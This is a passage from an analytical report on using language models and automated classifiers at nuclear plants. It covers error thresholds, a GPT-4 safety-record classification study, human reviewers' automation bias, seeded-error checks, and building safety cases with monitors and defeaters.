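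The report derives the threshold that saves the most money. If a correct automatic decision is worth V and a wrong one costs C, automating a decision with confidence p pays as long as pV is at least (1 − p)C, which means

p ≥ C / (V + C).

In the report's example, a correct decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the confidence threshold is 96%. At that level, four wrong decisions in 100 cost as much as the other 96 save.

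The cost-optimal threshold depends heavily on C, the cost of an error. According to the report, estimates of C usually include only direct costs, such as reclassifying a report and spending the wrong amount of effort on it. If a missed defect cost $1 million, the threshold would rise to 99.99%. A plant that set one threshold from average costs would accept the same error rate for a broken office chair as for a safety pump. The report advises starting well above the cost-optimal threshold, partly because software's confidence estimates are nearly always inaccurate.

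For comparison, the report also says that people make 95 to 99% of these decisions correctly. The figure rests on "anecdotal experience" and comes from a company that sells the software alternative, but Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* also notes that people make mistakes when they sort reports by hand. Software should not have to be perfect, since people are not. However, comparing overall accuracy would not show whether people or software miss serious defects more often, and software may repeat one mistake across every similar report.

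The report suggests finding errors by saving a copy of each record when the software processes it and comparing the copy with the final version. If someone has changed the rank, the software was probably wrong. But if the software ranks a leaking pump too low and nobody looks at the record again, the rank never changes and the decision counts as correct. This method can miss the most dangerous errors, and any accuracy figure based on it would be too high.

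The chance of catching a sorting error depends partly on which human checks remain. At one utility in the EPRI report, automatically sorted reports skipped the screening step but still went to a management review. SJF Ventures does not say which checks remained in its case. ScottMadden encourages plants to ask whether every report still needs to reach the screening committee. A plant that removes the committee loses a group of people who might have noticed a misranked defect.

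These results are only indirect evidence about language models. The EPRI report mostly describes classifiers, which can choose the wrong item from a fixed list but cannot hallucinate text. ScottMadden also treats report sorting separately from tools based on language models.

Nuclearn also sells language models. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (2025) reports that the company's 32-billion-parameter model, Gamma2, was in use in the United States, Canada and Britain. It credits the model with solving a long-standing feedwater pump problem at a Texas plant in under four hours. The article appears to be a reworked company announcement, and one success doesn't show how often the model's diagnoses are wrong. In August 2026, NuScale announced that it was adopting AtomAssist, Nuclearn's assistant for engineers. Nuclear Engineering International (2026)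 reports a cut in search times of up to 80%, but this is probably a forecast, since the figure came with the announcement.

### GPT-4 on Canadian station records

Ontario Power Generation, which runs CANDU reactors in Canada, has published much more detail about a similar tool. Its employees file station condition records, the Canadian equivalent of condition reports. In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the records that concern workers' safety, such as those describing an injury or exposure to a hazardous substance, rather than reactor safety.

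The team took 100,000 records that staff had classified, of which 9,642 were safety-related. They gave GPT-4 the text of each record and changed the instructions several times after looking at its mistakes. The first version described safety events in general terms, and GPT-4 flagged most of the records as safety-related. Staff at the company tend to mention safety in reports about almost anything, because it helps set a job's priority. In later versions, the team listed specific criteria and explained that a corrective action does not by itself make a record safety-related. In the last version, they also asked for a score from 0 to 100 so that the company could choose its own threshold.

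The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last two apply its rates to the whole sample.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Safety records found | Records flagged for people to read | Safety records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 29.3% | 99.2% | about 80,100 | about 80 |
| Specific criteria | 78.9% | 89.3% | about 28,700 | about 1,030 |
| Criteria and a score, threshold 70 | 77.1% | 78% | about 28,300 | about 2,120 |
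| For comparison: always "not safety-related" | 90.4% | 0% | 0 | 9,642 |

The version with the lowest accuracy missed by far the fewest safety records, while a program that found none would have had the highest accuracy. With the lowest-accuracy version, people would still have had to read four-fifths of the records. Versions that saved more hours also missed more events.

de Costa and colleagues call the scoring version their best result. On their published figures, the version before it had higher accuracy and missed about half as many safety records for nearly the same amount of reading. The score's real advantage is that a plant can lower the threshold to catch more events. The study describes no separate set of records for a final test, so the results may also be somewhat flattering. On the other hand, some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may have been errors in the original labels, since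 people sometimes disagree about what counts as a safety event.

Station records often contain technical language that GPT-4 might not interpret correctly, but the researchers expected it to perform adequately because records about safety events seldom depend on such language. A model can identify exposure to a chemical without information about the equipment involved. Ranking a leaking pump is harder because it requires information about what the pump does and whether the plant can do without it. The results therefore can't be applied to equipment defects.

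A later master's thesis, *Practical Application of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Power Generation Industry* (de Costa, 2025), describes software that finds and expands jargon in CANDU documents by combining a language model's judgement with fixed rules and statistical methods. Expanding acronyms is difficult because many have several meanings and rarely appear in public training data. For example, "SDS" can mean "safety data sheet" or "shutdown system", so a record that says "SDS not available" could describe missing paperwork for a cleaning product or the loss of a system that shuts down the reactor. A glossary can list both meanings, but the software has to use the rest of the record to choose between them. De Costa argues that good instructions and a glossary can let a company postpone costly further training of a model.

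The 2024 study tested GPT-4 on past records, and the team considered the results good enough to justify a pilot. They intended the tool to add a check to the manual process, with people verifying every record it copied into the safety database. This verification would catch false alarms, but staff would find missed events only if they also kept reading the records that GPT-4 had not flagged.

### The NRC's assistant

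The NRC uses language models in its own offices, separately from its unfinished AI strategy. In August 2025 it launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the tool answers from NRC documents instead of the web. The chatbot also has built-in instructions, including the agency's mission and principles of good regulation, so employees do not have to type them each time. Staff may choose whether to use it.

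The NRC's public inventory for 2025 lists only four uses of AI, two of them deployed. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that it has many more but grouped them together, and that most are still pilots. The agency has tested models from OpenAI and Google on public data and is considering wider use of AI in Microsoft 365. Staff review the projects every month, and Sall expects some to fail.

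Such broad entries make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model helps with routine correspondence or with reviewing a licence application. The difference also matters to licensees, because a reviewer's model may share errors with the one an applicant used for drafting. FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said at a symposium in March 2026 that experts are "always looking at the outputs". The NRC does not appear to have published how many errors those experts find or how long the checking takes.

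### What nobody has published

No plant, vendor or regulator discussed here appears to have published how often its tool misses significant defects in daily use, though some may well know. The EPRI report calls error tracking a critical part of automation, so plants that followed its advice should have at least partial records.

Figures on overrides, where a person rejects the software's suggestion, are also missing. If staff override only two suggestions in 1,000, the software may be very good, or staff may be accepting its suggestions without checking them. A plant could tell the difference by adding some records with known errors and counting how many of those errors staff correct.

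Public error reports are unlikely to show how well language models perform in daily use. US plants must report certain events to the NRC, but a wrong rank or a poor search result is not in itself reportable. The public would probably hear of such an error only if it contributed to a reportable event and investigators traced the cause to the software.

An independent audit could measure missed defects directly. Auditors would take a random sample of the reports that the software had ranked low and ask engineers to rank them again without seeing the software's rankings. If the engineers found no missed defects among n reports, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed defects in low-ranked reports would be about 3/n, by the same formula as for the simulated rod commands.

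A clean sample of 3,000 reports would put the limit at one in 1,000. At ten minutes per report, the audit would take 500 hours, about 9% of the saving claimed in Nuclearn's case. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still allow the 33 missed defects in the earlier example. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, engineers would have to re-rate about 30,000 reports, which would use up most of the hours the software had saved.

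## How well people catch a model's errors

Almost every use described so far ends with a person checking the model's output. An engineer reviews the draft, staff look up the cited sources, or an operator decides whether to act on the advice. These checks make a plant safer only if the person finds and stops the errors.

### What effective oversight needs

In the earlier example, a draft evaluation of a new pump seal falsely states that the new material has the same temperature limit as the old one. To stop this error, a reviewer needs:

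- competence, meaning enough knowledge of the pump to see that the temperature limit matters in an accident;
- time to look up the limit instead of judging whether the sentence sounds right;
- independent information, such as the maker's data sheet, which the reviewer can find without relying on the model's choice of documents;
- authority to refuse the draft, even if that delays the repair;
- a failure that can be seen, such as a conflict between the draft and the data sheet.

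If any of these is missing, the reviewer may well approve the draft, and the signature on the evaluation will look the same as if none were. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person into an AI system as a "liability sink", someone to take responsibility, yet may expect that person to resolve problems that can't be directly explained or aren't always easy to identify.

### Early research on automation

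The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with human oversight in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. They also lose the skill of running the process by hand if they seldom do it, and they have to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

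Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished "misuse" of automation, relying on it too much, from "disuse", ignoring it when it would help. False alarms often cause disuse. In a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance as a matter of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their finding that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot to think about. This suggests that such checks are unreliable in a busy control room, and that telling operators to be careful may not help much.

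Automation bias leads to two types of error, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not point out. An engineer who accepts the false temperature limit makes an error of commission. If the draft never mentions that the seal touches oil, and the engineer doesn't think of it either, that is an error of omission.

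### Experiments with wrong advice

Recent experiments confirm that some people follow wrong advice from AI, but how often they do so depends on the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases (143 cases) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 cases). The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the groups probably differed in age, selection and motivation as well as training, so the result doesn't show that training made the cadets more careful. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

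Experts, too, can accept a model's wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI support, they switched from their initial answer to the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, meaning that experts gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments. This rate understates the problem because it includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong, so the expert could not have been misled. If experts could have been misled in only 140 assessments, for example, the rate would have been 27%. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make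 the resulting estimates less accurate. The effect of time pressure is uncertain because the data allowed only a descriptive comparison.

Wrong advice from people may do as much harm as wrong advice from a model. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays. Those given inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. A second reviewer at a plant who reads the first reviewer's comments could be misled in the same way.

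The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably.

UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments using answers from language models. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States sets of 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. They found a mismatch between how reliable people thought the answers were and how reliable they actually were. Mark Steyvers, one of the researchers, said that users can be misled because the models do not normally indicate how confident they are.

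Nuclear staff may do better than the participants in many of these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. Its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so it may have counted one twice.

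An engineer who signs a safety evaluation has a reason to look for errors, but the tumour experiment also involved experts. None of these studies measured how many errors a reviewer finds in a long technical document, which a plant needs to know before it can rely on human review of drafts.

### No results for licensed operators

No published experiment appears to have measured how well licensed operators catch a language model's errors. NuHF-Claw's tests used students and a simulated operator. There also appears to be no published experiment that measured how well nuclear engineers catch errors in drafts containing a known number of them. Specialists found serious mistakes in the drafting trials, but nobody knows how many they missed.

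The closest work is at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to find out what affects people's trust in AI and how this might apply at nuclear plants. They sorted the papers by main subject:

- 21 on trustworthiness, which includes reliability and how well a system can explain itself;
- nine on the system's performance;
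- six on the risk that users perceive;
- five on operators' skill.

In one analysis of many earlier studies, people who were more competent with AI and more expert in their task tended to trust AI more, while age made no significant difference. This could matter for staffing, because an experienced engineer might be better at spotting an error but less inclined to look for one. People facing higher risk relied on automation more in some settings and used it less in others. In one study, people facing higher risk became more accurate because they spent longer checking.

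Yamani and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. They were testing in experiments whether colour-coding a model's output changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. They were also extending the work to compare university students with Idaho staff, though neither group represents a control-room crew well.

Much of this research studies how to increase trust so that plants will adopt the tools, but for safety it matters more whether people trust a tool only as much as it deserves. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, defines trustworthiness as a property of the AI system and trust as the user's willingness to act on its results. Its maturity model grades an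 AI system from 1 to 4 in five areas, one of which is how well the developers know the system's performance. Level 4 in that area requires measuring how well users do their own task with the system. The paper describes level 4 as an aspiration for most systems, and none of the plant tools described so far has a published measurement of this kind.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Kovesdi, Yamani and colleagues propose a way to make that measurement in *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025). Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. The standard measure of ability is

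d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of false statements a reviewer flags, and F is the share of true statements they flag by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A larger d′ means the reviewer is better at telling false statements from true ones.

Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of the false statements in a model's drafts and 20% of the true ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. After months of good drafts, the reviewer becomes less suspicious and flags 2% of the true statements. If d′ stays the same, the reviewer now catches about 53% of the false ones. This could look like progress, because the reviewer works faster and raises fewer needless queries. A plant would notice the decline only if it knew which statements were false.

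Reviewers can't be relied on to judge the tool's accuracy from their own experience. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on how giving feedback affects people's opinion of a system. In one, participants checked a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes rated the system as less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked each result right or wrong. All the groups thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. When the task involved opinion (choosing the words that best indicated a text's topic), correcting the system had no such effect, and participants thought it was improving when it was not.

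Many plant documents contain both types of task. An engineer who keeps correcting a tool's pressure limits might come to distrust it too much, while one who mostly adjusts its wording might trust it too much.

### When people have to test a model

Idaho's GAINE framework, which separates verification, validation and benchmarking, also shows where a developer needs people to evaluate a language model. Boring and colleagues list an automated method and a human one for each type of test at each stage of a model's life. The human methods are:

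| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Experts check the data's requirements and origin | Experts review the design requirements | Experts review readiness for operation | Experts requalify the system periodically |
| **Validation** | Users review whether the data is ready | Users review the model's tuning | Users test the system in their own work | Users' work undergoes periodic audit |
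| **Benchmarking** | Experts compare collections of documents | Experts compare models in pairs | People work with rival versions | The organisation tracks long-term effects |

In their framework, Boring and colleagues say people are indispensable when no objective measure can show whether an output is correct or complete. People are also needed when the output has a safety-critical use, when a model takes over a task that people used to do, and when a plant wants to reuse a model for a new purpose. The researchers pay particular attention to "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer hides the model's lack of knowledge.

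All these conditions apply to a tool that drafts 50.59 evaluations. The framework allows a graded approach in which a low-risk tool gets fewer tests, so a developer with few resources does not have to use every method in the table.

Boring and colleagues give the example of MIRACLE, Idaho's small model for searching NRC documents. Automated scores did not always agree with people's assessments, so a version could do well on the standard measures but still have shortcomings in use. The paper reports this briefly and gives no figures.

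The most useful entries in the table for human oversight are the tests and audits of users at work, since they could show how many errors people catch while using the tool. The framework does not yet specify how many people should take part or what to measure. The expert reviews are less helpful because an expert who signs off a model's answers can miss a plausible error for the same reasons as an ordinary reviewer. Developers should therefore give experts the correct answers or enough time to find them.

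### Adelard's analysis of human supervision

Adelard says that how much supervision an AI system needs, and how much is possible, depends mainly on three factors: how critical its function is, how much it does by itself, and what its interface lets people see and question. Greater autonomy makes supervision both more necessary and more difficult. With a highly autonomous system, people may be able to do little more than review logs and look for trends afterwards.

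The consultancy Adelard describes three levels of human involvement. When a person is "in command", the AI acts only when asked and only on specified tasks. A person "in the loop" mediates all decisions or the most important ones, and a person "on the loop" supervises the system and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers "in the loop" the most realistic level for nuclear uses, but suggests keeping a person in command for more critical uses or while a plant is introducing a new system.

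Having a person at any of these levels is not enough by itself. Adelard compares the supervisor to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who has to recognise that the car is driving dangerously and take control early enough to avoid a crash. With a control-room adviser, the crew therefore must have time to check a recommendation before the plant's condition forces them to choose.

Adelard divides a person's response to an error into steps. In the pump example, an engineer suspects an error because the seal's temperature limit looks too high, confirms it against the data sheet and reports it to whoever manages the tool. An investigation traces the error to an outdated page in the document store. Staff stop using the affected drafts to control the error, then replace the page to prevent it from happening again.

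The tool must keep logs and show which documents it used, or the investigation of an error will stall. Engineers need someone to report suspected errors to, and should be free to raise a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. If they only correct their own draft, the faulty page stays in the document store and the same error will appear in the next engineer's draft.

Adelard uses medical terms to describe how AI systems fail. A "pathology" is an unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination, with causes in the data, the algorithm or the software. It may produce symptoms that people can observe. For instance, an attentive reader could notice if a model gave two different limits for the same seal in one document. But a wrong and highly plausible output may have no symptoms, like the "undetectable" failures in Adelard's risk table.

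A reviewer who waits for something to look odd will miss an error that has no symptoms. Only a check against independent information can reveal it. Asking the model for its reasons is a weak substitute, since Adelard considers current AI unable to meaningfully explain why it produced an output. Adelard calls for more research into how people could detect AI errors without relying on explanations.

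**Competence and the loss of skill.** Adelard lists several things users need to know, including how AI systems fail, how to judge data and how language can be ambiguous. It also says that people who take ownership of an AI's output should be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. A plant can easily meet this condition when it introduces a drafting tool, because its engineers have spent years writing evaluations. Meeting it becomes harder as those engineers retire and are replaced by people who have only edited drafts.

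Bainbridge's argument about operators also applies to engineers, although a desk reviewer has more time to recover a forgotten skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who got fluent help from language models felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. Nobody appears to have followed nuclear engineers long enough to measure how quickly their skills decline.

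Adelard also considers using AI as a second check. The operator decides first, and the AI raises an alert if its answer differs. This keeps the operator in practice, at least at first. However, operators might come to rely on the AI to find their mistakes, and those running the plant might then be tempted to automate the task completely.

### How many errors two reviewers leave

Plants often deal with the limits of one reviewer by adding another. If a model's draft contains 20 errors, for example, and the first reviewer catches 90% of them, two remain. A second reviewer who is independent and equally good would leave 0.2 errors on average, but one who catches only half of what the first missed would leave one error.

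| Second reviewer | Errors left, on average | Drafts with at least one error left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 88% |
| Catches 90% of the errors the first missed | 0.2 | 18% |
| Catches 50% of the errors the first missed | 1 | 64% |

The last column assumes that every error is equally likely to get through, but the errors that get past the first reviewer are likely to be the most plausible ones. Two engineers with the same training may also share a blind spot, as two similar models can. A second reviewer who has seen the first one's signature may read less carefully too, so the last row is probably closer to reality than the one above it.

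The result gets worse if both reviewers see only the passages that the model retrieved. Suppose reviewers could detect four of the 20 errors only by checking other documents, such as a newer revision or a report of a similar seal failing elsewhere. If each reviewer independently catches 90% of the other 16, an average of 1.6 remain after the first review and 0.16 after the second. Including the four that neither reviewer can find, the draft still has 4.16 errors on average. A third reviewer with the same passages would reduce this only to about 4.02.

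Suppose the second reviewer also searches the plant's documents without the tool and finds half of the four hidden errors. The average falls to 2.16. In this example, the separate search removes far more errors than having an extra person read the same pages.

A model can also leave out important information from its sources. Shin tested this with 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous condition. When asked for all significant findings, the four models reported the second condition almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second condition in only 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The cases were invented, and language models graded all the answers while Shin only spot-checked them, but the differences are very large.

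An engineer might ask whether a data sheet supports a new seal's temperature limit. The model could answer correctly but omit a note on the same sheet that the material swells in oil. A reviewer who reads only the answer would have no reason to ask about oil. People also miss things when a task narrows their attention. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

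### Remedies for weak checking

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having people write down their own answer before they see the model's reduces over-reliance. This gives the method the most direct experimental support of the remedies here, though not from nuclear work. It does not eliminate over-reliance. Experts in the tumour study abandoned 38 correct initial answers after seeing the AI's, although that study was not designed to test this remedy.

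The time needed to make an independent judgment first depends on the task. An engineer can rank a condition report in a few minutes, then compare the result with the model's rank and investigate any disagreement. Writing a whole evaluation first would defeat the purpose of a drafting tool. A reviewer could instead spend half an hour listing the limits that the new seal must meet and the ways it could fail, then check whether the draft covers them. This shorter check might also catch omissions, but no published study appears to have tested it.

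**Checking sources.** According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make over-reliance on AI worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Tools that open the cited page at the right line should therefore help, because a reviewer can compare a stated limit with its source in seconds. The research also fits the finding that people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes extra work.

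There is less evidence that visual aids help. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), researchers coloured every phrase of a model's answer according to a score for factual accuracy. Participants preferred this version to plain text, trusted it more and found it easier to check. These ratings do not show that people caught more errors. If the software gave a false temperature limit a good score, a reviewer might skip it because of its colour. Yamani and colleagues' experiments on colour-coding should be more informative if they count the errors that people miss.

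Reviewers also need their own search, or a separate system asked a broader question, to find what a draft leaves out. In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin had an independent model look for anything important that the first model had left out, and the second model recovered every omitted finding. A plant could use such a model to prompt its reviewers, as long as they do not treat an empty list of omissions as proof that the draft is complete.

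**Seeded errors.** A plant can add known errors to drafts and count how many its reviewers find. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a plant adds S errors, reviewers find s of them, and they also find n real errors, the estimated number of real errors in the draft was

N = nS / s.

Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 seeded errors and nine real ones. If they also catch 90% of real errors, there were about ten, so one probably remains. This estimate is rough, because 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 70% to 97%. It is also too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones. A plant should therefore seed errors of the types that its own tool makes and include some omissions.

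Nobody appears to have published a trial of seeded errors in nuclear documents. Seeding errors can measure reviewers' ability to spot errors separately from their general suspicion of the text, as signal detection theory does, if the plant also records how many true statements they reject. It might also keep reviewers alert, although Honeycutt and colleagues' results suggest that people who keep correcting errors could come to underrate the tool. A seeded error could end up in an approved document, so the plant should use copies that nobody can issue. It should also tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed.

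A plant can set a minimum time for reviews. If each page had 20 checkable statements, the 208-page draft from the Everstar demonstration would contain 4,160. A reviewer with one 40-hour week would have about 35 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm a number on a linked page but not to repeat a calculation. The plant could allow more time, or require full checks only for limits and other statements that affect safety. No study appears to have compared these rules.

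The evidence that training helps is indirect, because the cadets' lower error rate could have other causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly affects how they use it later. If so, trainees should see a tool make convincing mistakes in their first sessions, before a run of good answers leads them to stop checking.

A plant could preserve skills by having engineers write some evaluations without the tool and operators practise with the adviser switched off. US operators already have regular requalification training that could include such sessions, but engineers who review drafts have no equivalent licence to renew. The research does not establish how much practice is enough. A plant could start by having engineers write one evaluation in ten without the tool, then adjust that share according to how well they find deliberately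 planted errors.

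## Building a safety case for a language model

Test results, monitors and human checks can each give a licensee some reason to trust a tool. To justify using it, the licensee has to combine them into one argument and answer the objections. British regulators expect such an argument, called a safety case, and a US licensee could use the same structure to decide whether to adopt a tool and on what conditions.

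### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the new pump seal withstands 120 °C". Evidence is a fact that is relevant to the claim, such as the record of a laboratory test. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to build safety cases. It limits writers to five standard kinds of argument step, such as splitting a claim into parts. Where possible, the steps should be deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the sub-claims are true. If the main claim doesn't follow from the sub-claims, the writer has to add a side-claim that fills the gap. Adelard did this in a mock case for ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in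 the nuclear sector*. Adelard argued that a system is acceptably safe because it meets its requirements, which needed a side-claim that any system meeting those requirements would be safe.

The method also requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or unproven. A rebutting defeater, such as a record of the same seal failing at 110 °C, contradicts the claim. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if the laboratory tested a different material by mistake, the test doesn't show whether the seal is good.

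*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim with an unanswered defeater as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. The team can refute the defeater with evidence or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that answering a defeater often changes the case, because it may require new claims or tests.

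This rule prevents a team from letting an average hide a serious doubt. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, in which the team reports the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. A score of 9|10 would look good even if the unresolved defeater were a missing emergency limit. Both approaches depend on the team thinking of the right objections and not dismissing them too easily. To address this, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why the team included or dismissed each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement and the possible impact, so that a later reviewer can audit the decision.

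Assurance 2.0 also uses "confirmation measures" to judge the strength of evidence. One common measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose a tool that finds the right limits gives genuine page references 99% of the time, and a tool that often finds the wrong limits gives them 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, and its logarithm is close to zero. Genuine references are therefore almost no evidence that the limits are right.

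### What the case has to cover

Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can establish enough confidence in an AI component considered alone. It therefore makes the safety case for the "AI-modulated system", which is all the people and technology whose behaviour the AI influences. This includes the model, its training data, the software around it, the monitors, the users, the procedures and the outside suppliers. Adelard avoids the more usual term "AI-enabled" because it assumes that the AI is a benefit. *R-BED* (2026) also includes in its definition of a configured system items that are easy to overlook in a language model, such as its prompts, the tools it can use and its permissions.

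Adelard gives three arguments that a licensee could make for such a system:

- The plant can tolerate any output the AI produces.
- A wrong output could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- A wrong output could cause a hazard, but using the AI removes or reduces a larger one.

A real safety case may use all three arguments for different hazards. Even the argument from tolerance is not sufficient alone, because it would apply equally to a random number generator that chose settings within the safe limits. The licensee would still have to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment, because British law requires it to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

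Most uses of language models in this field depend on the argument that something else will catch the model's errors. The safety case must therefore show what would catch them, how quickly and how often.

### Monitors and recovery paths

Adelard describes three types of monitor. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range the AI was designed for. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits.

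Health monitors are the weakest of these for a safety case because they usually depend on the model they are checking. Adelard advises against treating a model's confidence value as a probability. This also limits what the uncertainty estimates and neuron studies described earlier could contribute. Environment monitors work well for simple measurements but not for complex inputs. For example, ordinary software can check that a temperature is between 0 and 400 °C, but it can't easily check that an operator's question resembles the questions in the tests.

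Behaviour monitors are easiest to design when the output is a number. Adelard separates the range of normal operation, the range in which the supplier has shown that the AI works well, and the range that the hazard analysis shows to be safe. Suppose an AI system sets the flow of cooling water through a heat exchanger, and only high flows are dangerous. Its monitor could use these invented limits:

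| Flow (litres per second) | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | Normal | None |
| 60 to 70 | Unusual, but tested and safe | Record the event and let the AI correct itself |
| 70 to 80 | Safe, but untested | Freeze the valve and hand control to an operator |
| Above 80 | Unsafe | A mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening this far |

The monitor has to act early enough for its response to work. If the flow can rise by 2 litres per second every second, and the monitor and valve need three seconds to respond, the monitor must act by

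80 − (2 × 3) = 74 litres per second.

The limit of 70 in the table leaves some margin. If the monitor only sounded an alarm and an operator needed 30 seconds to take control, the same calculation would give a limit of 20 litres per second, and the alarm would have to sound during normal operation. The operator can be part of this recovery path only because the monitor freezes the valve first.

A sentence has no scale like this on which it could drift towards a boundary. "The crew has 72 hours to restore the pump" is either right or wrong for the plant's present condition, so the monitor would have to know the correct answer to detect an error. Adelard points out that if conventional software could work out the correct output for every input, the plant would use that software instead of AI.

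Ordinary software can still check parts of a sentence, such as whether the cited page is current and contains the figure 72, but not whether the page applies to the pump that failed. A second AI model might judge that, but the licensee would then need evidence about the second model and about errors the two models share. Adelard suggests making the monitoring model simpler and easier to explain, which is practical for choosing valve positions but much harder for judging technical prose.

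For some outputs, it is better to have conventional software test the AI's proposal before anyone uses it. Adelard gives the example of running an AI's planned actions on a digital twin. Frequent errors by the AI are then acceptable, as long as the test reliably rejects its bad proposals.

### A search assistant for technical specifications

Suppose a licensee wants an assistant that finds pages in one reactor's technical specifications and their bases. The assistant runs on the plant's own server and has no connection to plant equipment. When a user types a question, the language model chooses up to five pages but does not write an answer, and ordinary software displays exact copies of those pages.

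Adelard expects a safety case to be relatively straightforward for a system that only retrieves documents, and substantially harder for one that summarises or processes them.

The top claim could be: "For as long as version 1.0 of the assistant is in service, trained staff can use it to find pages in this reactor's technical specifications without adding unacceptable risk that the crew will apply a wrong limit." This follows the pattern in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), where the top claim covers a defined scope and the system's whole life. Using the assistant to write a 50.59 evaluation would be outside that scope and would need a separate case.

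| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents:** the store holds every current page and no superseded ones | Daily automatic comparison with the plant's document control system | An amendment takes effect before the next comparison |
| **Copying:** users see each page exactly as approved | Conventional software testing, since no AI is involved in the display | A table continues onto a page that the assistant doesn't show |
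| **Retrieval:** the assistant omits an applicable page in fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions | About 3,000 tests without a failure | The test questions are easier than real ones |
| **People:** staff confirm a limit in the controlled document before acting on it | Trials with deliberately wrong pages | Staff stop checking after months of good results |
| **Upkeep:** the other sub-claims stay true after changes | Version control, retesting, logs and withdrawal rules | Someone changes a component without notice |

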